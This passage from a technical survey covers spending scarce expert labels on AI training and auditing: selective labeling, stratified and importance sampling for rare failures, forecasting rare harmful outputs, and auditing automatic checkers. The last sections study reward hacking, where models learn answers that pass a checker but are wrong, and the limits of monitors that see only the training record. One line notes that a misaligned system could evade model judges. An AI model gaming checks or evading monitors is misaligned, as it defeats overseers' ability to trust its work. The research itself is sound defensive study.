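2. CARE keeps the majority answers it considers most reliable, 10% to 25% of the math problems depending on the model, and gives them less weight the less reliable they seem.
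3. For the remaining problems, another classifier predicts the gap, and CARE buys the correct answers where it expects the largest gaps.
4. CARE drops the other problems from that training step and updates both classifiers with the purchased answers.

The table shows average scores on six math benchmarks, in percent. The "true gap" column is for an idealized rule that uses the correct answers.

| Model | Before training | No answers bought | 20% at random | 20% by entropy | 20% by true gap | CARE, 20% | All answers |
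|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Obtaining 20% of the answers at random was no better than obtaining none, presumably because the wrong majority answers to the other problems still did harm. Selecting by entropy made little difference. For the 8B model, CARE achieved 95% of the improvement that came from using all the answers, compared with 52% for random selection.

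Better selection explains only part of that advantage, because CARE also drops unreliable problems and the other methods in the table don't, which is how it could beat a rule that knew the true gaps. The random and entropy methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the purchased answers. The cleanest test of selection compares the rule that knew the true gaps with random purchases, since both kept every majority answer. The rule scored 4.1 points higher on the 8B model, 2.8 on the 4B and 1.4 on Phi-4-mini, but no higher on the 1.7B. Replacing CARE's predicted gaps with random choice also lowered its performance, so selection did contribute.

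On logic puzzles, selecting by entropy gave erratic results. It scored 13% with the 4B model, compared with 30% for random selection, and 30% with the 8B model, compared with 11%. CARE scored 85% and 91% respectively, and added only about 8% to training time. However, one answer to a puzzle lets software grade all eight solutions, so it provides much more feedback than a specialist's verdict on a single research plan.

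#### Preference labels

Several other recent studies test selection on preferences, where no answer key exists. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings. The method, from Google DeepMind, generates 16 responses to each prompt and asks for a comparison of the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of ordinary training on 200,000.

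It is unclear how much of this tenfold saving comes from selection, because the new method also updated the model after every 64 labels, while the ordinary one collected all its labels on the original model's responses. Asghari and colleagues credit both the selection and the updating with enormous gains. They also expect a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, extrapolating from far smaller runs.

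In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of how the response pair is chosen. For each prompt, they generated responses from 30 models and compared several ways of choosing two for a language model to judge. They used each resulting dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

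| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Dueling bandit (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| A small and a large Qwen model, no judging | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

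The dueling bandit found good responses, as intended, but it often compared two strong ones, and a model learns little from such a comparison. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked much better. With this approach, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

In the last row, though, always preferring a large model's response to a small one's required no labels and gave the best fine-tuned model. For fine-tuning on common tasks, the contrast between responses seems to matter more than the judge's verdict. But this shortcut produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two other training algorithms. It would also be of little use for research plans if the larger model's plans weren't reliably better.

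These results seem to contradict Zhao and Jun, who prefer near-ties, but the goals differ. A near-tie can help a reward model learn the exact boundary between better and worse while giving a language model little to imitate. Researchers have also applied a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues in opposite ways. *CoAct* (2026) cites it for a baseline that picks the pairs whose ordering is least certain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also follows it, but chooses the prompts on which the model is most uncertain and then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference.

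Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from targeted selection over random selection. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on preferences that other AI models supplied during training, and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. In one of those six, the judge preferred the trained model to the original in 85% of comparisons with random selection and 66% with targeted selection. Targeted selection prevented some collapses in general ability, mostly with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the harmlessness task, but other runs that used it still collapsed.

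They also count computing time against targeted selection, which took 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training instead of 9. That matters when an AI model supplies the labels almost for free. But if each label takes a specialist half an hour, even a modest saving of the specialist's time is well worth three more minutes of computing.

Selecting which outputs to label has also had disappointing results when the goal is to measure models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tested Kossen and colleagues' Active Testing and a rule that picks the prompts with the most dissimilar answers, and found that both consistently did worse than random sampling. Methods that predict preferences from numerical representations of the text moderately reduced the number of labels needed in a few settings. Ye and Benton's null result, also on small samples of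 labels, is consistent with these findings. General uncertainty is an unreliable guide to which outputs to label, and the larger gains have come from scores designed around what a label changes in training.

### Why targeted selection fails

Every score depends on the model's own estimates, which can be badly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. Miscalibration can lead the developer to skip the labels it needs most. Suppose the model gives a group of plans a 95% chance of being good when the true figure is 60%. The developer values a perfect label on each plan at 0.10 and doesn't buy it. Accepting a plan unread loses 0.2 on average, while a perfect label would gain 0.6, so each label was worth 0.80.

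Outliers cause the opposite mistake. A plan written in a mixture of three languages may get the highest uncertainty score in the batch, but labeling it provides little information about any other plan. In the accept-or-reject example, its label can't be worth more than 0.67, while a label that improves the decision on each of 500 similar plans by 0.01 is worth 5.

Estimates are worst at the start, when the model has few labels to learn from. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up phase that chooses pairs without using any earlier answers. CARE doesn't rely on any majority answers during its warm-up. Even after the warm-up, its classifier was less accurate with the 1.7B model, so Wang and colleagues had it keep only 10% of the majority answers in math and none in logic.

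Selection also biases the sample. A reward model trained mostly on close calls may be poor at judging ordinary plans, and the usual error estimates no longer apply, because earlier answers influenced which questions came next. To get a guarantee despite this, Zhao and Jun's main algorithm collects a fresh label for every pair it chose, once it has finished choosing, and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. This roughly doubles the number of labels the main phase needs.

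Human specialists may need much longer for a close call than for an easy one, and may judge it less consistently. These experiments couldn't detect either problem, because Asghari, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues all used AI models as judges, and Wang and colleagues used known answers. If close calls take an hour each and randomly chosen outputs take twenty minutes, each label from targeted selection has to be three times as useful to match random selection for the same amount of expert time.

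### Keeping a random share

A simple safeguard is to spend part of the budget at random. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* includes a method of this kind, which uses targeted selection most of the time and uniform sampling with probability ε. If targeted selection would draw output i with probability s_i, the mixture draws it from the N outputs with probability

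$$q_i = (1 - \varepsilon)\, s_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

Because every output now has some chance of selection, inverse-probability weighting can correct the bias. Each label gets a weight of 1/(N q_i) relative to uniform sampling, and this weight cannot exceed 1/ε. If the random share is 20%, no label counts more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample. If the share is 1%, a label could count a hundred times as much, and one unusual plan could dominate the estimate.

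A developer with 2,000 half-hour judgments could use 400 on randomly chosen plans and 1,600 on targeted ones. The random labels measure overall quality and also reveal miscalibration. If the model gives 100 of the randomly chosen plans about a 95% chance of approval and specialists approve only 60 of them, the developer knows not to trust the scores used to select the targeted plans.

The developer can also use the random share to test the selection method. It trains one reward model on 200 of the random labels and another on 200 targeted ones, then compares how well they predict the 200 random labels held out from training. If the targeted labels don't produce the better reward model, the remaining budget can go to random selection.

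## Finding rare and high-stakes failures

The share of the budget spent on random review will almost certainly miss the one plan in 10,000 that destroys a database. Whether a developer can accept that depends on how much harm a single failure does. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A dull plan for an offline experiment is a low-stakes failure, because training can correct the habit before it does much harm.

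In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a high-stakes setting in which a system has to do its task well on average and avoid even a single catastrophe while in use. They assume that people can recognize a catastrophe if they examine the output, but that it isn't practical to examine every output.

An audit budget large enough to estimate average quality can be far too small to rule out rare disasters. Suppose a good plan gains 1 and a plan that wrecks a live system loses 10,000. Using the model is worthwhile only if fewer than about one plan in 10,000 is disastrous. With 100 random audits, a developer can estimate average quality to within a few points. But even if all 100 are clean, the disaster rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which is 300 times too high. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about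 30,000 clean audits, or 15,000 specialist hours.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with the example of a carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. Random testing would take at least 100 million miles to show that the car is worth releasing. The alternative is to focus testing where failures are more likely.

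### Dividing the budget between groups

*Stratified sampling* divides the outputs into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Let group h contain N_h of the N outputs, let S_h be the standard deviation of its results, and let n_h be the number of labels it gets. If each sample is a small part of its group, the variance of the estimated overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_h \frac{N_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

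One more label in group h reduces the sum by about N_h²S_h²/n_h² and costs c_h. If an hour of expert time bought a bigger reduction in one group than in another, the developer could improve the estimate by moving hours there. At the best allocation, the reduction per hour is therefore the same in every group. Setting these ratios equal and taking square roots gives, for a total budget C,

$$n_h = C \, \frac{N_h S_h / \sqrt{c_h}}{\sum_j N_j S_j \sqrt{c_j}}$$

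Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times its spread, divided by the square root of the cost per label. When labels cost the same in every group, this rule is called *Neyman allocation*. *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) traces it to papers by Tschuprow in 1923 and Neyman in 1934.

Suppose a developer has 100 specialist hours to review 10,000 research plans. Of these, 500 interact with live systems and take two hours each to review. The rest run offline and take half an hour each.

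| Group | Plans | Actually bad | Spread | Hours per label | Labels if all bad plans count equally | Labels if a bad live plan costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 9,500 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 140 | 4 |
| Live systems | 500 | 20% | 0.40 | 2 | 15 | 49 |

The first allocation estimates the share of bad plans, which is 1.95%, with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. That is only slightly smaller than the 1.05 points from spending the same hours on plans drawn at random from the whole pool. The 15 labels on live-system plans would find only about three of the 100 bad ones.

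In the last column, the goal is to estimate the average loss instead of the number of bad plans. A bad live plan counts as 100, which multiplies the spread of that group by 100, so 98 of the 100 hours go to it. Accountants follow similar logic when they sample by monetary value. Even so, 49 labels would find only about ten of the 100 bad live plans. To catch them all, specialists would have to read the whole group, which would take 1,000 hours.

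Gains are also modest on real data. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to guess how much a larger model's results would vary within each group of test questions. The mean squared error was 83.7% of that from random sampling, compared with 91.4% when allocation was based only on group size. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that using different review rates for two groups can save up to 12.9% of human reviews when a model's scores predict human ratings well in one group and poorly in the other.

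The formula requires the spread of each group, which the developer doesn't know before buying labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates it from a model's scores, but reports that this went wrong for one group. The scores there were so confident that the group's allocation fell from 25 labels to five, although it still contributed substantial uncertainty. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates its estimates of the spread as labels arrive.

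Rare failures are difficult for any such method. If one output in 1,000 fails in some group, a sample of 15 labels will contain no failures 98.5% of the time. A developer who puts the observed spread of zero into the formula will then buy no more labels in that group.

### Drawing suspected failures more often

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to individual outputs. The developer draws suspicious outputs more often than they occur in ordinary use, then corrects for this with a form of inverse-probability weighting. If p(x) is the chance of drawing output x in ordinary use and q(x) is its chance in the audit, the estimated failure rate from n labels is

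$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} \, y_i$$

where y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues show that when a case x fails with probability f(x), the variance is lowest if q(x) is proportional to p(x) times the square root of f(x). A case with a 4% chance of failure should therefore come up twice as often as an equally common case with a 1% chance.

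In practice the developer has only an estimate of f, and errors in that estimate matter a great deal. Suppose a model has produced a million outputs, of which 100 are dangerous. A risk score flags 10,000 outputs, including 90 of the dangerous ones, and the developer can obtain 1,000 expert labels.

| Share of labels on unflagged outputs | Expected failures found | Chance of finding an unflagged failure | What one unflagged failure adds to the estimate, per million |
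|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (uniform sampling) | 0.1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.5% | 1,980 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 0.1% | 9,900 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 0.01% | 99,000 |
| 0% | 9 | 0 | – |

If the developer labels only flagged outputs, the estimate settles at 90 failures per million, no matter how many labels the developer buys. If the score had missed 90 of the dangerous outputs instead of 10, the estimate would settle at 10 per million, a tenth of the true rate.

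Giving unflagged outputs 1% of the labels makes the estimate unbiased, but this helps little in a single audit. In 9,999 audits out of 10,000, the audit finds no unflagged failure and the estimate still averages about 90 per million. In the remaining audit, it jumps to about 99,000 per million, nearly a thousand times the true rate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy or give infinite variance.

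*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends drawing a share of the sample at random to limit the weights, the same safeguard as for targeted selection.

### Learning where to look

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built a risk score from the failures of weaker agents. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. After 300,000 attempts in training, the typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so its failures were too rare to learn from. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a *failure predictor* on the training records to estimate the chance of failure from each starting position.

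Each attempt in the search sampled many starting positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and attempts continued until the agent failed. For the median agent, finding a failure took 5 attempts instead of 1,000 for the car and 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. The reported speedups were 198 and 3,100 times. A simpler method, which reran the positions that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 attempts for the humanoid. In one case, this method found no failures because the agent had learned to handle those positions without becoming safe in general.

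Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure but a good estimate has to cover every common way of failing. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 750 attempts with the predictor instead of 11,000 for the car (14 times fewer), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes between finding failures and estimating their rate in language models.

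Software detected these failures, so a specialist did not have to review each attempt. If each one took a specialist half an hour, 33 attempts would be feasible, but 15,000 would take 7,500 hours. The method also relies on the final agent failing in roughly the same ways as its predecessors.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research had people search for failures. Their system continued short stories, and a classifier was supposed to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. After training the classifier on ordinary examples, they paid contractors to write injuries it would miss, then retrained it on the contractors' examples. The training data included 1,492 examples that contractors wrote unaided, 12,514 automatic paraphrases, and 4,904 examples written with a tool that suggested changes.

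This training made failures harder to find. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, the averages were 13 and 26 minutes. But the researchers could see no difference on ordinary stories. They had people label 100,033 new examples at least twice each, more than 200,000 judgments in all, and found 2,447 injuries. Each of the four classifiers they compared missed either two or three of these, so they could not tell which was the most reliable.

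Time to failure therefore takes much less effort to measure, but it depends on who is searching. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers, using the same tool with different tactics, found more blatant ones. Redwood's team later said the results were weaker than it had hoped, and suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' examples.

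### Forecasting and estimating rare behavior

Recent work on language models looks for signs of risk in outputs that are themselves harmless. A request that a model refuses today might get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each request in a small test set, then predict how high it will be for the worst request in a much larger set. If one request in n has a chance of at least p_n, they find that for large n, roughly,

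$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

The method fits α and β to the ten riskiest requests in the test set, then extends the line to estimate the risk from rarer requests. For example, if the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance, the formula predicts about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

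When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also used forecasts to choose which of two models should generate test requests on a fixed computing budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same one. When the choice changed the highest risk found by more than a factor of 100, they chose the better model 79% of the time.

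The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they assume that future requests resemble the test set. Users who adapt their requests to the model would break that assumption. Most of the experiments also calculated the probability of a specific harmful text instead of judging outputs. Judging 100 outputs for each of 1,000 requests would take 100,000 labels, far too many for specialists.

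*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the number of outputs that need judging. It first shows that sampling one answer per request can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

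Angell and colleagues then apply importance sampling: they draw answers from an altered version of the model that is more prone to harmful output, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At half an hour per answer, a specialist would still need 250 hours for one request, so a model did the judging. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable, misaligned system could evade them. They also found that innocently rewording a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

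Other methods reach rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model to produce the event more often while limiting how far it drifts from the original. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. They tested only models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true rates they could verify. In their tests, the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which edits an output step by step, found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

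In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to identify half-finished outputs that seem more likely to end in failure, and periodically shift the sampling budget toward them. The method does not use an altered model.

### Failures nobody thought to look for

All these methods need a description of the failure, examples of it, or a score that rises as the failure gets closer. An expert who reads only what these methods find will see the kinds of failure somebody already had in mind. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search can miss a behavior by looking in the wrong place, and can find failures too rare to matter in practice.

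The usual response is to reserve part of the budget for random tests. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside those chosen by the predictor, and using the failure rate estimated from the random tests if they find several failures. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone. An unexpected failure in the random sample also gives the developer a new kind of failure to search for.

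How well this works depends on how common the unexpected failure is. With 400 random labels, a developer has a 98% chance of seeing a kind of failure that affects one output in 100, but only a 4% chance if it affects one in 10,000. The reply therefore holds for common failures but hardly at all for rare ones. Searchers who use different tactics can find more failures, as Redwood's researchers did when they found some that their contractors had missed. The better protection against a rare catastrophe that nobody has imagined is to restrict what the system can do, so that no single output can cause one.

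## Auditing an automatic checker during reinforcement learning

When a program decides which answers earn a reward, for example by running a model's code on a set of tests, a rare failure can become common if training rewards it. An *accepted error* is an answer that passes this automatic check but would fail a more trusted one, such as a fuller set of tests or a specialist's review. If the developer can't apply the trusted check to every answer, it has to choose which passing answers to audit and how training should treat the errors it finds.

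### How training rewards an accepted error

*Group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. As in the tests of CARE, the model writes K answers to each prompt, and the algorithm converts their rewards, r, into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

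Suppose a pass earns a, a failure earns b, and k of the K answers pass. Each passing answer is then (a − b)(K − k)/K above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a − b, which leaves

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

With 16 answers, a passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. If all 16 pass, the advantage is zero, because no answer is better than average. Giving a lone pass the largest advantage makes sense when the checker is right, since a lone correct answer to a hard problem is well worth learning from, but a wrong answer also gets 3.75 if it is the only one the checker accepts.

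Errors that the checker accepts can displace correct answers during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. In their simplest example, a model has three possible answers to one prompt: a correct one, an error that the checker accepts and an answer that it rejects. Training strengthens each accepted answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the accepted error 30%, training strengthens the error one and a half times as fast as the correct answer. The average reward keeps rising while a growing share of the accepted answers are wrong.

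### Two worlds with the same training record

Moya and colleagues consider whether a developer could notice this from the training record alone. They assume the record includes every prompt, answer and checker verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients, but no other information about which answers are correct. They also assume that the checker never changes and accepts every correct answer.

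The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of answer, X and Y, in both worlds, but only the X answers are correct in the first and only the Y answers are correct in the second. A model that starts with the same parameters and makes the same random choices will then produce identical training records in both worlds, with the same answers, rewards and updates at every step.

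A monitor that uses only the record has to give an X answer the same label in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because the chances of error in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. The monitor also can't be used to determine whether there are any errors at all, because the record would be the same if X and Y were both correct.

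The same argument applies to any method that adjusts training using only the record. If the adjustment makes Y answers rarer without making X answers rarer, it reduces errors in the first world but reduces correct answers in the second. No such method can therefore guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. This includes the common penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

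The result rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. A person who knows what a program is supposed to do, or a language model that knows enough about programming, can exclude one of the two worlds by reading the code. Both rely on knowledge that more verdicts from the same checker can't replace.

### Adding a correction from audits

Audits provide information about correctness that the checker lacks. Moya and colleagues use them in a method called *projected audit correction*:

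1. The developer audits a random share of the answers that the checker accepted.
2. From the errors it finds, it estimates h, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make accepted errors more likely. Inverse-probability weighting accounts for the errors it didn't audit.
3. It removes the part of h that lies along g, the direction that increases the checker's reward. Call the remainder h⊥.
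4. It updates the model along g and against h⊥, with a strength λ:

$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\, h_{\perp}$$

Because the correction is perpendicular to g, it doesn't slow the growth in acceptance at that moment. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, so any probability the correction removes from errors goes to correct answers. Errors become less common when λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than h·g, meaning that the correction reduces them faster than training on the checker increases them. The guarantee assumes that the audits cover every error the model might make, though partial audits can work if the correction they produce points in roughly the right direction.

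Moya and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, which rewrote sequences of digits according to rules. The checker looked at only part of each answer, and the prompts made it easy to find a wrong answer that would pass. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. These are averages over five random seeds.

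The method did much worse in a later comparison on a model with 3 billion parameters. *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, by Li and colleagues, reports that the original version made the model collapse after a single step, so they had to adapt it. Even with audits of 28% of passing answers, accepted errors rose from about 25% to 65% of all answers. This was one run of an adapted method, so the result isn't conclusive. Li and colleagues point out that the method keeps the checker's reward for every accepted error and only adds a correction on top, whereas their own approach changes the reward.

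### What a caught error should earn

A developer can give a caught error b, the reward for an ordinary failure, but this doesn't always discourage the error. If every passing answer in a group is an error and the developer catches them all, the whole group has the same reward and every advantage is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages those errors. It still encourages the errors in groups that nobody audited.

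Li and colleagues therefore give each caught error a *reflected penalty* of 2b − a, which is as far below the failure reward b as the pass reward a is above it. In one of their tests, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught error gets −2.5. The table shows the effect on a group with four accepted errors and twelve ordinary failures.

| Reward for each error | Advantage of each error | Advantage of each failure |
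|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The reflected penalty exactly reverses the advantages in such a group. Even so, random audits may not be enough. If the developer audits whole groups with probability π, the average advantage of an error in a group like this is

$$(1 - \pi)A - \pi A = (1 - 2\pi)A$$

This is negative only if π is above one half. When the developer audits a third of the groups, training still encourages the errors a third as strongly as it would without audits. A heavier penalty has no effect, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty and cancels the increase, so the developer can't make up for rare audits the way a tax authority can with heavier fines.

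### Starting with the groups where few answers pass

*Low-pass audits* avoid this problem by auditing some groups with certainty. The developer starts with the groups that have the fewest passing answers and checks every pass in each group until the budget runs out. Suppose five groups have 1, 3, 6, 10 and 16 passing answers, and the budget covers a third of the total, or 12 audits. The first three groups use ten of them. The developer audits the fourth group with 20% probability, which brings the expected total to 12, and skips the fifth.

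The next table shows why this order makes sense. It assumes a reflected penalty and groups of 16 in which every passing answer is an error.

| Passing answers | Advantage of each before the audit | Audits needed | Change in advantage per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1 | 7.50 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 8 | 1.94 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

One audit in the first group changes the total advantage of the errors as much as fifteen audits in the third. Li and colleagues prove that this order minimizes the total advantage of accepted errors among methods that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit is never worth more in a group with more passes, and it covers only a single update, not a whole training run.

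### Tests on two coding tasks

Li and colleagues ran the experiments in two existing environments for studying accepted errors. In the LeetCode environment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 programming problems per training step. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote eight answers to each of 32 arithmetic problems. In both environments, the trusted check was another program. When training began, about a quarter of the models' answers were already accepted errors. Training continued for 40 steps.

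The LeetCode budget covered a third of the passing answers at each step, except in the runs that audited all or none of them. The ranges are for three seeds.

| What the developer audits | Reward for a caught error | Accepted errors, last ten steps | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one run) | – | 53% | 0 |
| Random individual passes | Reflected penalty | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| Random groups | Reflected penalty | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
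| Groups with the fewest passes | Reflected penalty | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Every pass | Same as a failure | 1–21% | All passes |
| Every pass | Reflected penalty | 0% | All passes |

Low-pass audits eliminated almost all the errors within about ten steps. They needed about half as many labels as random audits, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and shrank as errors disappeared. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of low-pass audits found an error, compared with 44% to 46% of audits in random groups.

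The difference also appeared on problems outside the training set, where accepted errors made up at most 0.3% of answers after low-pass audits and 49% to 62% after random-group audits. The share of correct answers was about the same after both. The accepted errors seem to have replaced wrong answers that the checker would have rejected, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have seen the benefit of the low-pass audits.

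The behavior spread further than the error rates show, because correct answers can also exploit the gap in the automatic checker, and training rewards the behavior there too. By the end of training, 84% to 95% of answers exploited the gap under random-group audits, compared with less than 0.4% under low-pass audits.

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked only with a suitable penalty for caught errors. In single runs that audited the eight lowest-passing groups at each step, accepted errors ended at 46% when a caught error earned the same reward as a failure, and at 0.04% with the reflected penalty.

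### When an unbiased correction trains worse

Auditing only the groups where few answers pass gives a biased picture of the batch, because it misses errors in groups where many pass. Inverse-probability weighting could match the result of a full audit on average, but it makes individual updates much noisier.

For example, a Countdown-Code group might contain four accepted errors and four failures. A pass earns 1.2, the reflected penalty is −0.8, and the developer audits each pass with a probability of 28%. To match a full audit on average, a caught error needs a reward of about −5.9. If the developer catches one error, that reward lowers the group's average, and the three missed errors each get an advantage of +0.59. Averaged over all possible audits, the four errors' total advantage is close to zero, whereas a full audit would have made it strongly negative. Li and colleagues avoided this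 by not dividing by the standard deviation when they used this method.

A blog post from October 2026, *Audit the group, not the patch*, by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, corrects the advantages instead of the rewards. As Li and colleagues describe it, the developer audits a whole group with probability q and calculates the advantages A′ that the full audit implies. If Z is 1 for an audited group and 0 otherwise, each answer gets

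$$\hat{A} = A + \frac{Z}{q}\,(A' - A)$$

This matches a full audit on average, even when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. In the same group of eight, a full audit with the reflected penalty would give each error −0.94. With q at 28%, each error gets about −5.7 if the developer audits the group and +0.94 if not. The average is −0.94, but each update uses one of the two values.

Both corrections reduced errors in Countdown-Code, but the resulting models were less accurate on new problems. The table shows the results for the first seed, with accuracy given as the difference in percentage points from low-pass audits.

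| Audit method | Accepted errors, last ten steps | Audits | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0.08% | 1,403 | – |
| Every pass | 0.12% | 5,089 | +2.1 |
| Random groups, no weighting | 50% | 2,368 | −5.3 |
| Random passes, weighted rewards | 0.82% | 1,341 | −6.1 |
| Random groups, weighted advantages | 2.2% | 1,429 | −8.0 |
| Weighted advantages, more audits where few answers pass | 0.27% | 1,498 | −1.2 |

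Across all three seeds, models trained with weighted rewards were 6 to 12 points less accurate than those trained with low-pass audits, and models trained with weighted advantages were 8 to 12 points less accurate. Both corrections match a full audit on average, and models trained with a full audit stayed within about two points of those trained with low-pass audits, so the loss comes from noise and from how the developer distributes the audits. Li and colleagues couldn't determine which part of the noise caused the loss. On LeetCode, weighted advantages did about as well as low-pass audits, but accuracy there barely changed under any method.

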